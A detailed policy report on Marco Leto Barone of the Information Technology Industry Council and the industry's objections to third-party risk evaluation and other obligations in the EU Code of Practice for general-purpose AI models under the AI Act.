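# Marco Leto Barone's objections to systemic-risk obligations for general-purpose AI models

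## Who Marco Leto Barone is and which rules he objected to

Marco Leto Barone is the policy director who leads work on AI in Europe at the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies. In 2025 ITI and other associations objected that the draft EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI went beyond the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Their first example was a requirement that AI companies involve third parties in their risk assessments. Leto Barone's name does not appear on the document, so it is important to distinguish his own statements from those of ITI and the other associations that signed it.

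A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The AI Act regulates the model's provider, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because the Act treats those models as a source of systemic risk. The Code of Practice (the Code) is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they meet their duties. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and most of the argument over third parties concerns that chapter.

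### Leto Barone and ITI

Leto Barone worked for the European Commission before he lobbied it. According to The Org's *Marco Leto Barone*, he was a trainee in Luxembourg at DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department. The Commission later set up the AI Office, which supervises GPAI models, within that department. Before his traineeship, he interned in the Brussels office of the consultancy Brunswick Group, where he followed EU technology policy, consumer issues and financial services. He studied at Groningen, Deusto and Bologna.

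He joined ITI as a policy fellow in March 2019 and rose to policy director. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* describes him as leading ITI's European advocacy on artificial intelligence, "innovative technologies" and data. He has also been accredited as a lobbyist at the European Parliament. LobbyFacts' *ITI*, a data card drawn from the EU's lobbying register, has entries for him from March 2022 onwards, the latest running to October 2025.

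ITI has its head office in Washington and opened its Brussels office in October 2017. It represents 80 companies, according to the European Internet Forum. For the financial year ending in November 2023, it declared EU lobbying costs of €600,000 to €699,999 and twelve lobbyists, equivalent to six full-time posts. LobbyFacts lists 61 meetings with commissioners, their cabinets or directors-general since late 2014, though some are duplicates. ITI discussed AI at these meetings as early as October 2018. It discussed the AI Act specifically with members of Margrethe Vestager's cabinet in October 2022, and AI with Věra Jourová's cabinet in November 2023 and January 2024, before and after the political deal on the Act. The entries name the Commission officials present but not ITI's staff, so they are evidence of ITI's access but not of anything Leto Barone did.

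The GPAI rules bind some of ITI's members. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) names Google, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia as members, and Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) adds Apple, Amazon and Intel. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google announced that it would join other model providers in signing, but said it remained concerned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. When ITI objects to a duty on model providers, it speaks partly for the companies that would have to carry it out. Its claims should therefore be checked against the law, though this interest is no reason to assume they are false.

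ITI's positions are also not necessarily those of every member. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, belonged to ITI until September 2026, when it left over three bills in the US Congress to tighten control of chip exports. Anthropic supported the bills, while ITI was lobbying against them. An ITI spokesperson told Curi that opposition was the "broad consensus position" of the membership. Some members may likewise have disagreed with ITI's position on the Code, even where ITI signed a statement.

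### How the law works

The disputed rules are in three articles of the AI Act. Article 51 determines which models count as having systemic risk, Article 55 sets out the extra duties of their providers, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models that has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the model.

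Under Article 51, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission may make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. According to its questions and answers on the rules, the Commission can consider evaluations of the model, its number of users, how well it scales and what tools it has access to.

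Capabilities are hard to measure, so under the first route the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the total computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A chip that sustained a million billion (10^15) operations per second would take about 317 years to perform 10^25 of them, and ten thousand such chips would take a little under twelve days. Only a company with a very large computing cluster, or the money to rent one, can exceed the threshold.

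In late 2024 that meant "a handful of companies", according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which added that the number of companies could change. The Act's systemic-risk rules are aimed at the most advanced models of the day, but the threshold is a fixed number. If it stays the same while training runs grow, more providers will fall under the extra duties, so the Commission must amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of Article 51 dated 27 July 2026, when the first formal amendments to the Act took effect. Their most consequential change, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), was to postpone duties for high-risk AI systems, which belong to a different part of the law.

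Every GPAI provider, whatever the size of its model, has a set of basic duties. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists them: technical documentation, information for the companies that build on the model, a policy for complying with EU copyright law, a summary of the training content, and cooperation with the authorities. (Free open-source models are exempt from the first two.) For a model with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four more. The provider must:

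- evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing, that is, deliberate attempts to make the model behave dangerously, and keep a record of those tests;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
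- maintain an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The industry's objection about third parties concerns the first two duties. The Act assigns both to the provider, and neither mentions an outside evaluator. They also don't specify how many tests to run, who should run them or how much risk is too much.

A code of practice is meant to fill that gap. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes. The Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, aim to have the codes cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Signing is voluntary, but the duties bind every provider in the class. Article 55 gives providers three ways to show compliance. They can adhere to an approved code or follow a European harmonised standard, a technical specification that creates a legal presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. Providers that do neither must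 demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

In 2025, a company that didn't sign the Code would have to build its own case for compliance, because relevant standards were still lacking or only beginning to emerge, as ITI and its co-signatories wrote. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission also promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. If the Code required outside evaluation, a provider could refuse it only by giving up this easier route. A trade association therefore had good reason to fight over the Code's wording, even though signing was voluntary.

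### From the first draft to the joint statement

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The first draft appeared in November 2024, and ACT (2024), an association of app developers, dated its survey response 28 November. The experts issued the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December and took comments until 15 January 2025. The third draft followed on 11 March. The final version was due in May but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the GPAI rules began to apply on 2 August. The European Commission set the AI Office's enforcement to begin on 2 August 2026 for new models and 2 August 2027 for models already on the market.

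ITI put its name to the objections between the third draft and the final text. In May 2025 ten associations issued a joint statement, *Putting Simplification into Action*. Alongside ITI the signatories were:

- the Business Software Alliance, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe), DOT Europe and EuroISPA, which represent software, internet and technology companies;
- Allied for Startups;
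- four national bodies: Anitec-Assinform from Italy, the Confederation of Danish Industry, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, and the Polish Union of Entrepreneurs and Employers (ZPP).

They presented themselves as speaking for companies of all sizes, from model developers to the businesses that deploy AI systems.

The associations first cited the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, published a few weeks earlier, which made simpler regulation one of its five pillars. They quoted its statement that the AI Act's success would "depend on how workable its rules are in practice." They accepted that a code could be valuable because it could create legal certainty where standards did not yet exist. But they objected that the latest draft still contained requirements that were "unnecessarily complex, burdensome, and beyond the scope of the AI Act," and gave four examples.

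The first example was the "mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments", on which the associations did not elaborate. The second was complex notification and reporting requirements. The Act itself requires providers to report serious incidents, so the associations can only have been objecting to how much the draft added or how complicated it made the process. The third was "some copyright measures", which they did not identify. The fourth was an ambiguous effect on downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model.

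Only part of this concerns systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the draft's copyright section applied to all GPAI providers, while the section on systemic risk was relevant to "a small number" of them. The associations also made three charges without distinguishing them, though a requirement can be burdensome without going beyond the law, or go beyond it and cost very little. They repeated that the copyright measures fell outside the Act, but did not say which charge applied to each of their other examples. They cited no article of the Act, no clause of the draft and no cost. The joint statement is good evidence of what ITI wanted, but it gives a reader little basis for judging whether ITI was right.

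The associations wanted a final text that was "significantly simpler, less prescriptive and in line with the AI Act." They asked for the same approach in the template for summarising training content and the guidelines on which models and companies the GPAI rules cover, both of which the Commission was still preparing. They also asked for enough time to comply. They warned that without these changes, the Code would create legal uncertainty and discourage companies from signing.

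Other lobbyists had been more explicit two months earlier. Kroet's *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* includes an objection from Elias Papadopoulos, director of policy at DOT Europe, to mandatory third-party risk assessment before and after a model's deployment. He said that it was "not an obligation in the AI Act itself". In the same article, Boniface de Champris of CCIA complained of "burdensome external risk assessments." Both associations later signed the May statement with ITI. The article includes no quotes from ITI or Leto Barone, so Papadopoulos's words should not be attributed to Leto Barone, though they are close to the position his employer signed.

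Leto Barone has said little publicly about the Code. In July 2025, after the final text came out, he said in a statement reported by Andrews that companies would have to decide whether the Code was workable, and he called for clear Commission guidelines and enough time to comply. The parts Andrews quoted do not mention third parties. The objection to mandatory outside assessment came from ITI, through its signature in May. Since Leto Barone led ITI's European work on AI, it is reasonable to suppose that he helped shape that position or at least argued for it in Brussels, but this is an inference from his job.

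## Whether the Code asked for more than the AI Act

In May 2025, ITI and nine other associations complained that parts of the draft Code were "beyond the scope of the AI Act". They may have meant that the draft required something the Act doesn't, which can be tested by comparing the two texts. They may also have meant, more seriously, that the draft contained requirements no code under the Act may contain. Whether that is true depends on Article 56, which determines what a code is for.

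### Outside evaluators in the Act

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not specify who evaluates the model. Recital 114 comes closest, with providers testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", but recitals only guide a law's interpretation and create no duties of their own. Annex XI, which lists the technical documentation a provider must keep, requires a description of "internal and/or external adversarial testing" where applicable, so a provider that had tested everything in-house could still complete its documentation.

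Article 92 of the EU AI Act provides for outside evaluation by the regulator. The AI Office may evaluate a model when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a provider that refuses. Article 92 does not make such an evaluation a routine step before release.

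So legislators provided for outside experts to examine models in Article 92 but not in Article 55. This supports the milder charge that a code that always requires outside testing asks for more than the Act does. The more serious charge is harder to sustain. Under Article 56, codes should cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks, in proportion to those risks, and a rule about who carries out an evaluation fits that description fairly well. The words "as appropriate" in the recital don't settle the matter, because they could leave the choice to the provider or mean that some models need outside testing. On the second reading, a code is the natural place to specify which models do.

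### How the requirement changed

The Code's first draft already called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the AI Office and third-party evaluators (quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*).

The second draft of the Code attached conditions to outside assessment. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper by model providers, quotes two of them from Measure 16.1: the provider lacks the expertise or information to do the assessment itself, and it cannot show that its model adds no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. The companies wanted outside assessment to be optional, and encouraged only when both conditions held, which suggests that either one was sufficient under the draft. The draft also gave evaluators "grey-box and white-box" access, meaning a partial or full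 view of a model's internals.

In the third draft, Measure II.11.1 required external assessment before a model went on the market, and Measure II.11.2 covered assessment afterwards. Observers disagreed about whether this was an improvement. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed changes that made it "harder for providers to self-exclude", though evidently some still could. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, thought the role of external evaluations was still unclear.

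The final chapter is more precise. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model in addition to their own staff. Independence means that the evaluator does not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management, and reaches its conclusions free of the provider's control. Appendix 3.5 has two exceptions:

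- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk in question;
- the provider looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similarly safe models has three conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to arise than with the reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. And the provider must know of no other difference, such as in architecture or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. The reference model can be one that went on the market before July 2025, even if nobody outside the company had tested it, as long as the provider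 knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The provider decides for itself whether the conditions are met, but must justify its decision in a report to the AI Office.

After release, signatories must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories generally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

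### One release under three texts

Suppose a provider finishes a model that is much better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting software flaws, but no better at biology.

Under the Act alone, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, try to make it misbehave, document the attempts, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. The provider's own employees could do all of this, though the AI Office could still conduct its own evaluation under Article 92.

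Under the third draft, the provider would also have needed external assessment both before and after release. According to *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper, the provider would have had to submit capability forecasts and risk assessment plans only four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, usually before training had finished.

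Under the final Code, outside evaluators must test the model's ability to assist cyberattacks, because its higher scores rule out the exception for similarly safe models. The provider could probably rely on that exception for biological weapons, since models are compared separately for each risk. If it had no evaluator, it might spend eight weeks on the process, advertising for 20 business days and then allowing the testers another 20, which is appropriate for most evaluations under the Code. If nobody suitable applied, it could release the model without outside testing, but would have to explain why to the AI Office.

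The exceptions therefore help most with smaller or derivative models. If each of a company's flagship models outperforms the last, the company will need outside evaluators for almost every new flagship, unless it cannot find any.

### The companies' case against mandatory evaluation

The fullest version of the industry's case is in papers from the German lobby register, which covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government. *Key Considerations* and *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* do not name a company, while the position paper on the second draft comes from a group of model providers. A fourth paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, is probably Google's, because the Bundestag lobby register (2025) entry that lists it has the same time stamp, to the second, as Google Germany's entry in the Bundestag lobby register's *Detailansicht des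 Registereintrags* (2025).

These papers are evidence of the industry's reasoning, not of Leto Barone's own views. On one point, though, ITI and its co-signatories used almost exactly the same words as the model providers, who had complained in their position paper months earlier of "the mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments". The associations probably adopted the providers' complaint.

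The legal part of the argument rests on Recital 114, which *Key Considerations* interprets as letting providers choose between internal and external testing. This is hard to reconcile with the industry's other complaints. The position paper objects to a preamble that would write "non-binding recitals" into signatories' commitments, and *Key opportunities* objects to treating recitals as enforceable obligations. By the same reasoning, Recital 114 cannot bind the Code's drafters. The remaining argument, that Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, is reasonable but weaker.

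The practical part is stronger. Few outsiders can assess systemic risks at the level of the model, *Key Considerations* argues, and nobody has settled how to tell whether an external test is valid. A compulsory test by an unproven method could use up scarce safety staff and produce a number that means little. Google's probable paper adds that a requirement would create bottlenecks. (It also states that "independent testing should be preferred", without explaining how this differs from the third-party assessments it opposes.)

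*Key Considerations* proposed encouraging outside assessment when the model poses additional risk, the provider lacks the expertise to assess it, and qualified assessors are available. The first and third conditions have close counterparts in the final Code's exceptions. The drafters did not accept the second, so a provider with excellent testers of its own must still bring in outsiders. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether this requirement makes sense.

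The providers were least willing to compromise on security. They called deep access for third parties a "red line" because it could expose their models and intellectual property, and they wanted to limit evaluators to an API, the interface that ordinary software uses to send requests to a model. The worry is serious, since anyone who copies a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards. But Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators who see only a model's answers may miss risks that its internals would reveal.

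The final Code keeps deeper access for evaluators "as appropriate" and adds protections that reduce the danger but don't remove it. Evaluators need information-security protocols and must agree to protect confidential material. The provider can require background checks for anyone who might gain access to unreleased parameters. For testing after release, the provider can limit evaluators to its premises or hardware.

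### Conflicts of interest and the practice in other industries

The first problem Soder and Oueslati (2025) raise in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement for the think tank interface, is that a provider profits from releasing its model, while the methods for testing it leave the tester a great deal of discretion. Expertise inside the company does not solve this problem. They compare internal testing to writing one's own exam and then grading it, and cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies where such conflicts undermined assurance. The companies gave the immaturity of the science as a reason against outside testing. On this view, it is a reason for outside testing, because the choice of tester matters more when the methods are looser.

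Soder and Oueslati also point to other EU laws. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo external scrutiny every year, even though the technology is sensitive and few assessors existed when the rules came in. Medical devices and machinery can also require third-party checks. Soder and Oueslati ask why GPAI models should be exempt if syringes and boilers need such checks.

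This argument is persuasive as policy but less so as a reply to the claim about scope. It may even support that claim, because the Digital Services Act sets out its audit duty in the law itself, so EU legislators evidently can impose one when they want to. On the shortage of assessors, Soder and Oueslati suggested exempting providers that found nobody after a four-week search. The final Code gives a public call of the same length, 20 business days, as an example. Soder and Oueslati expected a firm requirement to draw new evaluators into the market, whereas the companies wanted the market to mature first.

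Advocacy groups lobbied as well as industry. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, said in the Bundestag lobby register's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025) that it wanted the Code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties.

A simpler reply to the companies is that nobody has to sign the Code, so Appendix 3.5 cannot impose a legal duty on a company that stays out. This answers the serious charge in its strictest form. The Code's content still matters to companies outside it, because the Act requires evaluation that reflects "the state of the art", and a widely followed code helps to define what that is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter might indicate the norms that will shape global expectations. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025)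 already uses the Code this way, comparing its appendices with the practices of eight companies, including the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

### Testing and auditing in 2026

By the end of 2026, some of the same companies had accepted a different kind of outside scrutiny. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX and the ITI members Google, Nvidia and OpenAI had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline.

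An auditor checks whether a company follows its procedures, such as whether the right person approved a release or whether staff recorded incidents. An evaluator tests the model itself, for example by trying to get it to plan an attack. A company with excellent procedures can still have a dangerous model. The Code requires outside testing of models in Appendix 3.5, but external assurance about a company's risk management only "as appropriate". The American commitment shows that large developers can tolerate outside scrutiny of how they work. It is weaker evidence that they now accept compulsory testing of each new model, especially since the commitment is voluntary.

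The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provides better evidence on testing. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), it reported that two OpenAI models, working unaided, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, and the network had no active defenders. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the models' cyber capabilities. At least one outside evaluator can therefore run demanding tests on models without their safeguards. But a setup error had given the models extra starting access, so the companies' point about immature methods remains relevant. One well-funded state institute also doesn't prove that there are enough evaluators for every provider and every risk.

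### From one sentence to a risk-management system

A single sentence in Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The final version of the Code's chapter on the Article 55 duties has ten commitments, down from sixteen in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a document that lays down how it will judge and control risk. For each new model it then identifies the systemic risks and works out scenarios in which they could cause harm. Four risks are always on the list:

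- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Next the signatory gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with risk tiers, which are defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the current model has not reached. If a risk is not acceptable after allowing for a safety margin, the signatory may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. The signatory explains its reasoning in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. For the most capable models, it sends the report again at least every six months unless an exception applies.

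Almost none of this detail is in Article 55, but the milder charge is weak here, because a code that only repeated the Act would be useless. Article 56 calls for codes to identify "the type and nature of the systemic risks" and to cover the procedures for assessing them, "including the documentation thereof". Named risks, tiers, frameworks and reports all fit that description.

Some of the Code's requirements are further from the Act's text. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and outline the techniques they plan to use to develop the current model over the next six months. These requirements are defensible because Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, but the forecasts partly concern models that don't yet exist. The rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk also goes further than the Act's duty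 to "assess and mitigate", although each provider sets its own criteria for what is acceptable.

The drafters made some of the changes the companies wanted. They dropped the demand for a risk assessment of each model four weeks after notification, and the provider now only has to have its general Framework in place by then. *Key Considerations* also called for dropping the tracking and reporting of near misses, events that could have become serious incidents but didn't, because the Act covers only actual incidents. The final text still includes near misses, mostly as information to consider when identifying risks or updating reports. The industry failed to get harmful manipulation removed from the compulsory list.

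### Where the draft covered less than the Act

Some of the people who had negotiated the Act complained that the Code asked for less than the Act did. In March 2025 seven members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about the Code's third draft. All were rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs for the Act, the members who handle a law for the Parliament and its political groups. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they were alarmed that assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

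The Act's definition of systemic risk supported them, since it includes harm to fundamental rights. The companies could answer that the same definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. In their paper on the second draft, they had used this argument to ask for the removal of large-scale discrimination from the list of systemic risks, saying that it depends heavily on how someone uses a model and isn't specific to the most capable ones. The argument works for some forms of discrimination, but it can't justify making fundamental rights optional as a category, because the Act names them.

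The final Code restored part of what the MEPs wanted. Signatories must now consider risks to fundamental rights and society when listing possible systemic risks, including risks to privacy, non-discrimination, freedom of expression and democratic processes. But only the four named risks are certain to be fully assessed, and the provider decides whether any of the others count as systemic. A provider could conclude that none does and assess nothing further on fundamental rights. The Code gives providers more freedom here than the Act's definition suggests, which the May 2025 joint statement did not mention.

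## Burden, legal certainty and innovation in Europe

Leto Barone neither endorsed nor condemned the final Code when it came out on 10 July 2025. Andrews reported that he left companies to judge whether it was workable, asked for clear guidelines and time to comply, and said ITI would watch how the Commission and the member states assessed the Code's fit with the Act.

Two associations that had signed the May statement with ITI gave differing verdicts on the Code the same day. In CCIA's *AI Act* (2025), Boniface de Champris said the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". He accepted that the safety measures were clearer but found them too prescriptive, citing external evaluations, and thought the copyright section had got worse. BSA (2025), the software association, saw "welcome improvements", including better protection of trade secrets and a closer fit with the scope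 of the Act, but still had concerns about some provisions. Leto Barone's quoted remarks are closer to BSA's in tone, but he committed himself to less than either association did.

### What compliance costs

Twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the Safety and Security chapter does not apply to some of them, such as the French developer Pleias, because their models are far too small.

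The few providers the chapter covers must repeat much of the work for each major model, including testing, outside evaluation and a report to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) also lists four responsibilities that a provider must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Management must then give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. A large company with a risk department and internal auditors can assign most of this work to existing staff, but a young company that has just crossed the computing threshold may have to hire.

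Neither CCIA nor BSA put a figure on the burden. The best-known estimate for the Act as a whole doesn't cover the systemic-risk obligations, because it was based on the Commission's original proposal, which had no duties for GPAI models. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted that the proposal would cost €31 billion over five years. It applied a compliance overhead of 17%, taken from a study for the Commission, to forecasts of AI investment.

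A useful estimate of the burden would count only the work that providers would not have done anyway, which may be much less than the full list for the leading developers. Many had already made voluntary safety commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul, which interface (2025) counts among the earlier attempts at AI governance. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its existing safety, security and transparency work fitted the Code. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that OpenAI did not have to start from nothing.

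If developers already do most of what the Code requires, it adds little to their workload, but it also adds little safety, except by making those practices harder to abandon. A passage from the Code, quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, describes it as guidance for meeting existing obligations without "imposing additional burdens". That can't be literally true for a provider that would otherwise have done all its testing in-house.

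### Twenty-three days

The complaint about time is easier to check.

| Date | Step | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline for a finished Code | 92 days before the duties began |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code | 23 days before |
| 18 July 2025 | Commission guidelines | 15 days before |
| 1 August 2025 | Commission and AI Board find the Code adequate | 1 day before |
| 2 August 2025 | GPAI duties begin | |
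| 2 August 2026 | AI Office can enforce the duties for new models | 388 days after the final Code |
| 2 August 2027 | AI Office can enforce them for models already on the market in August 2025 | 753 days after the final Code |

Leto Barone and the other associations were right about the delay. Because of it, companies lost 69 of the 92 days that the Act had allowed them. They had seen three drafts, but they could not know which of the disputed measures would be in the final version.

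It is less clear how much harm the delay did. BSA wrote that the Code would become "binding" in less than a month, but only the Act's duties began on 2 August, and no company had to sign the Code by then. Leto Barone asked for guidelines that granted sufficient time, but guidelines could do so only in part because the Act fixes the date. The extra time came from the year without enforcement. The Commission also said that during that year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

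The guidelines did settle one complaint in the May statement, that the position of companies building on someone else's model was unclear. A company that modifies a GPAI model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to exceed 10^25, which is the Act's threshold for an entire systemic-risk model. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model a little further on its own data, uses a tiny fraction of that. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it compares its own computation with a third of the relevant threshold.

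Other terms stayed open for much longer. The AI Office presented its proposal for judging whether outside evaluators are "adequately qualified" only on 15 July 2026, eighteen days before enforcement began, at a workshop attended by experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which announced the resulting report in October, describes a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence, and warns that the AI Office's views may change. The report on risk responsibilities followed a week later, with a detailed checklist for a measure that had been in the Code for fifteen months.

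Signatories can also raise questions in a Signatory Taskforce, which they set up and the AI Office chairs. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, they discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such a clause applies when a provider considers going further with its own model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office said providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. This restriction is important because a generous clause would let one careless company lower the standard for everyone, but what counts as "exceptional" is still open to dispute.

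Leto Barone's call for clear guidance has held up well, but the industry's requests were partly incompatible. In May 2025, ITI and its co-signatories wanted a "less prescriptive" text, which leaves more terms for someone to interpret later.

### Who signed and who refused

ITI had said it would watch the official assessment of the Code. The Commission and the AI Board concluded that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. That settled the question for the regulator, but a court could still read the Act differently.

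Most of the large Western developers then signed the code. The Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, several of them ITI members at the time. CCIA had predicted that signatories would be at a disadvantage compared with companies that stayed out. These companies evidently expected the advantages of signing to outweigh any disadvantage, or at least thought that refusing would be worse for them. Google said the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first.

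Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. The associations made the same complaint. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either, but their absence is weaker evidence of objection than Meta's public refusal.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. It called the rest of the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. This counts against the view that compulsory outside testing deterred companies from signing, since xAI signed the only chapter that contains it.

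### Whether the rules delay AI in Europe

The industry argues that the rules could delay releases, take skilled staff away from other work and discourage companies from signing the Code. Google warned that "steps that slow approvals" and requirements that exposed trade secrets could chill the development and deployment of models in Europe. It also wrote that widespread use of AI could add 8%, or €1.4 trillion a year, to Europe's economy by 2034. That estimate doesn't measure what the Code might cost, and Google did not say how much of the gain a delay would prevent.

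Neither the Act nor the Code makes a provider wait for the AI Office to approve a release. Any delay would come from preparation, mainly from finding outside evaluators and giving them time to work. A provider that starts early can do much of this alongside its own tests. This is harder if the provider changes the model shortly before release, because the evaluators may have tested a different version. The rule is meant to delay a release if the evaluators find a dangerous flaw.

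Companies have held AI products back from Europe. Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in 2023 after the Irish data protection authority asked for more information. In 2024 Apple withheld its Apple Intelligence features, citing the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The same year Meta said it would not release a multimodal model in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Meta was then in a dispute with regulators over training on Europeans' personal data.

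These cases make the mechanism believable because large companies gave up European users, at least for a while, over regulation. But all three happened before the GPAI duties applied, and the companies were responding to other laws. Better evidence would be a model that a provider released later in Europe than elsewhere, citing Article 55 or the Code as the reason. Even basic facts about availability can be hard to get. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September 2026 the Commission declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU. To show whether compliance diverts staff, the companies would have to publish how many people work on it and what those people would otherwise do.

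The prediction that companies would decline to sign is the easiest to test, and it was mostly wrong. Meta is the important exception.

### Access to the drafters

The associations complained that the drafters had asked too much, but two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, thought the drafters had listened too closely to industry. In *Coded for privileged access* (2025), they argued that large technology companies had a structural advantage. Model providers attended dedicated workshops with the experts who wrote the Code, while civil society groups were mostly limited to large online meetings, where they could submit short questions and vote on other people's.

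Members of the European Parliament made a similar charge about the last weeks of drafting. In a letter that Andrews quotes, they asked why most providers had "reportedly received the full text of the final draft" when nobody had consulted Parliament on significant changes to it. They said late edits had removed elements of public transparency and weakened risk assessment. The letter does not establish which providers, if any, received the full text.

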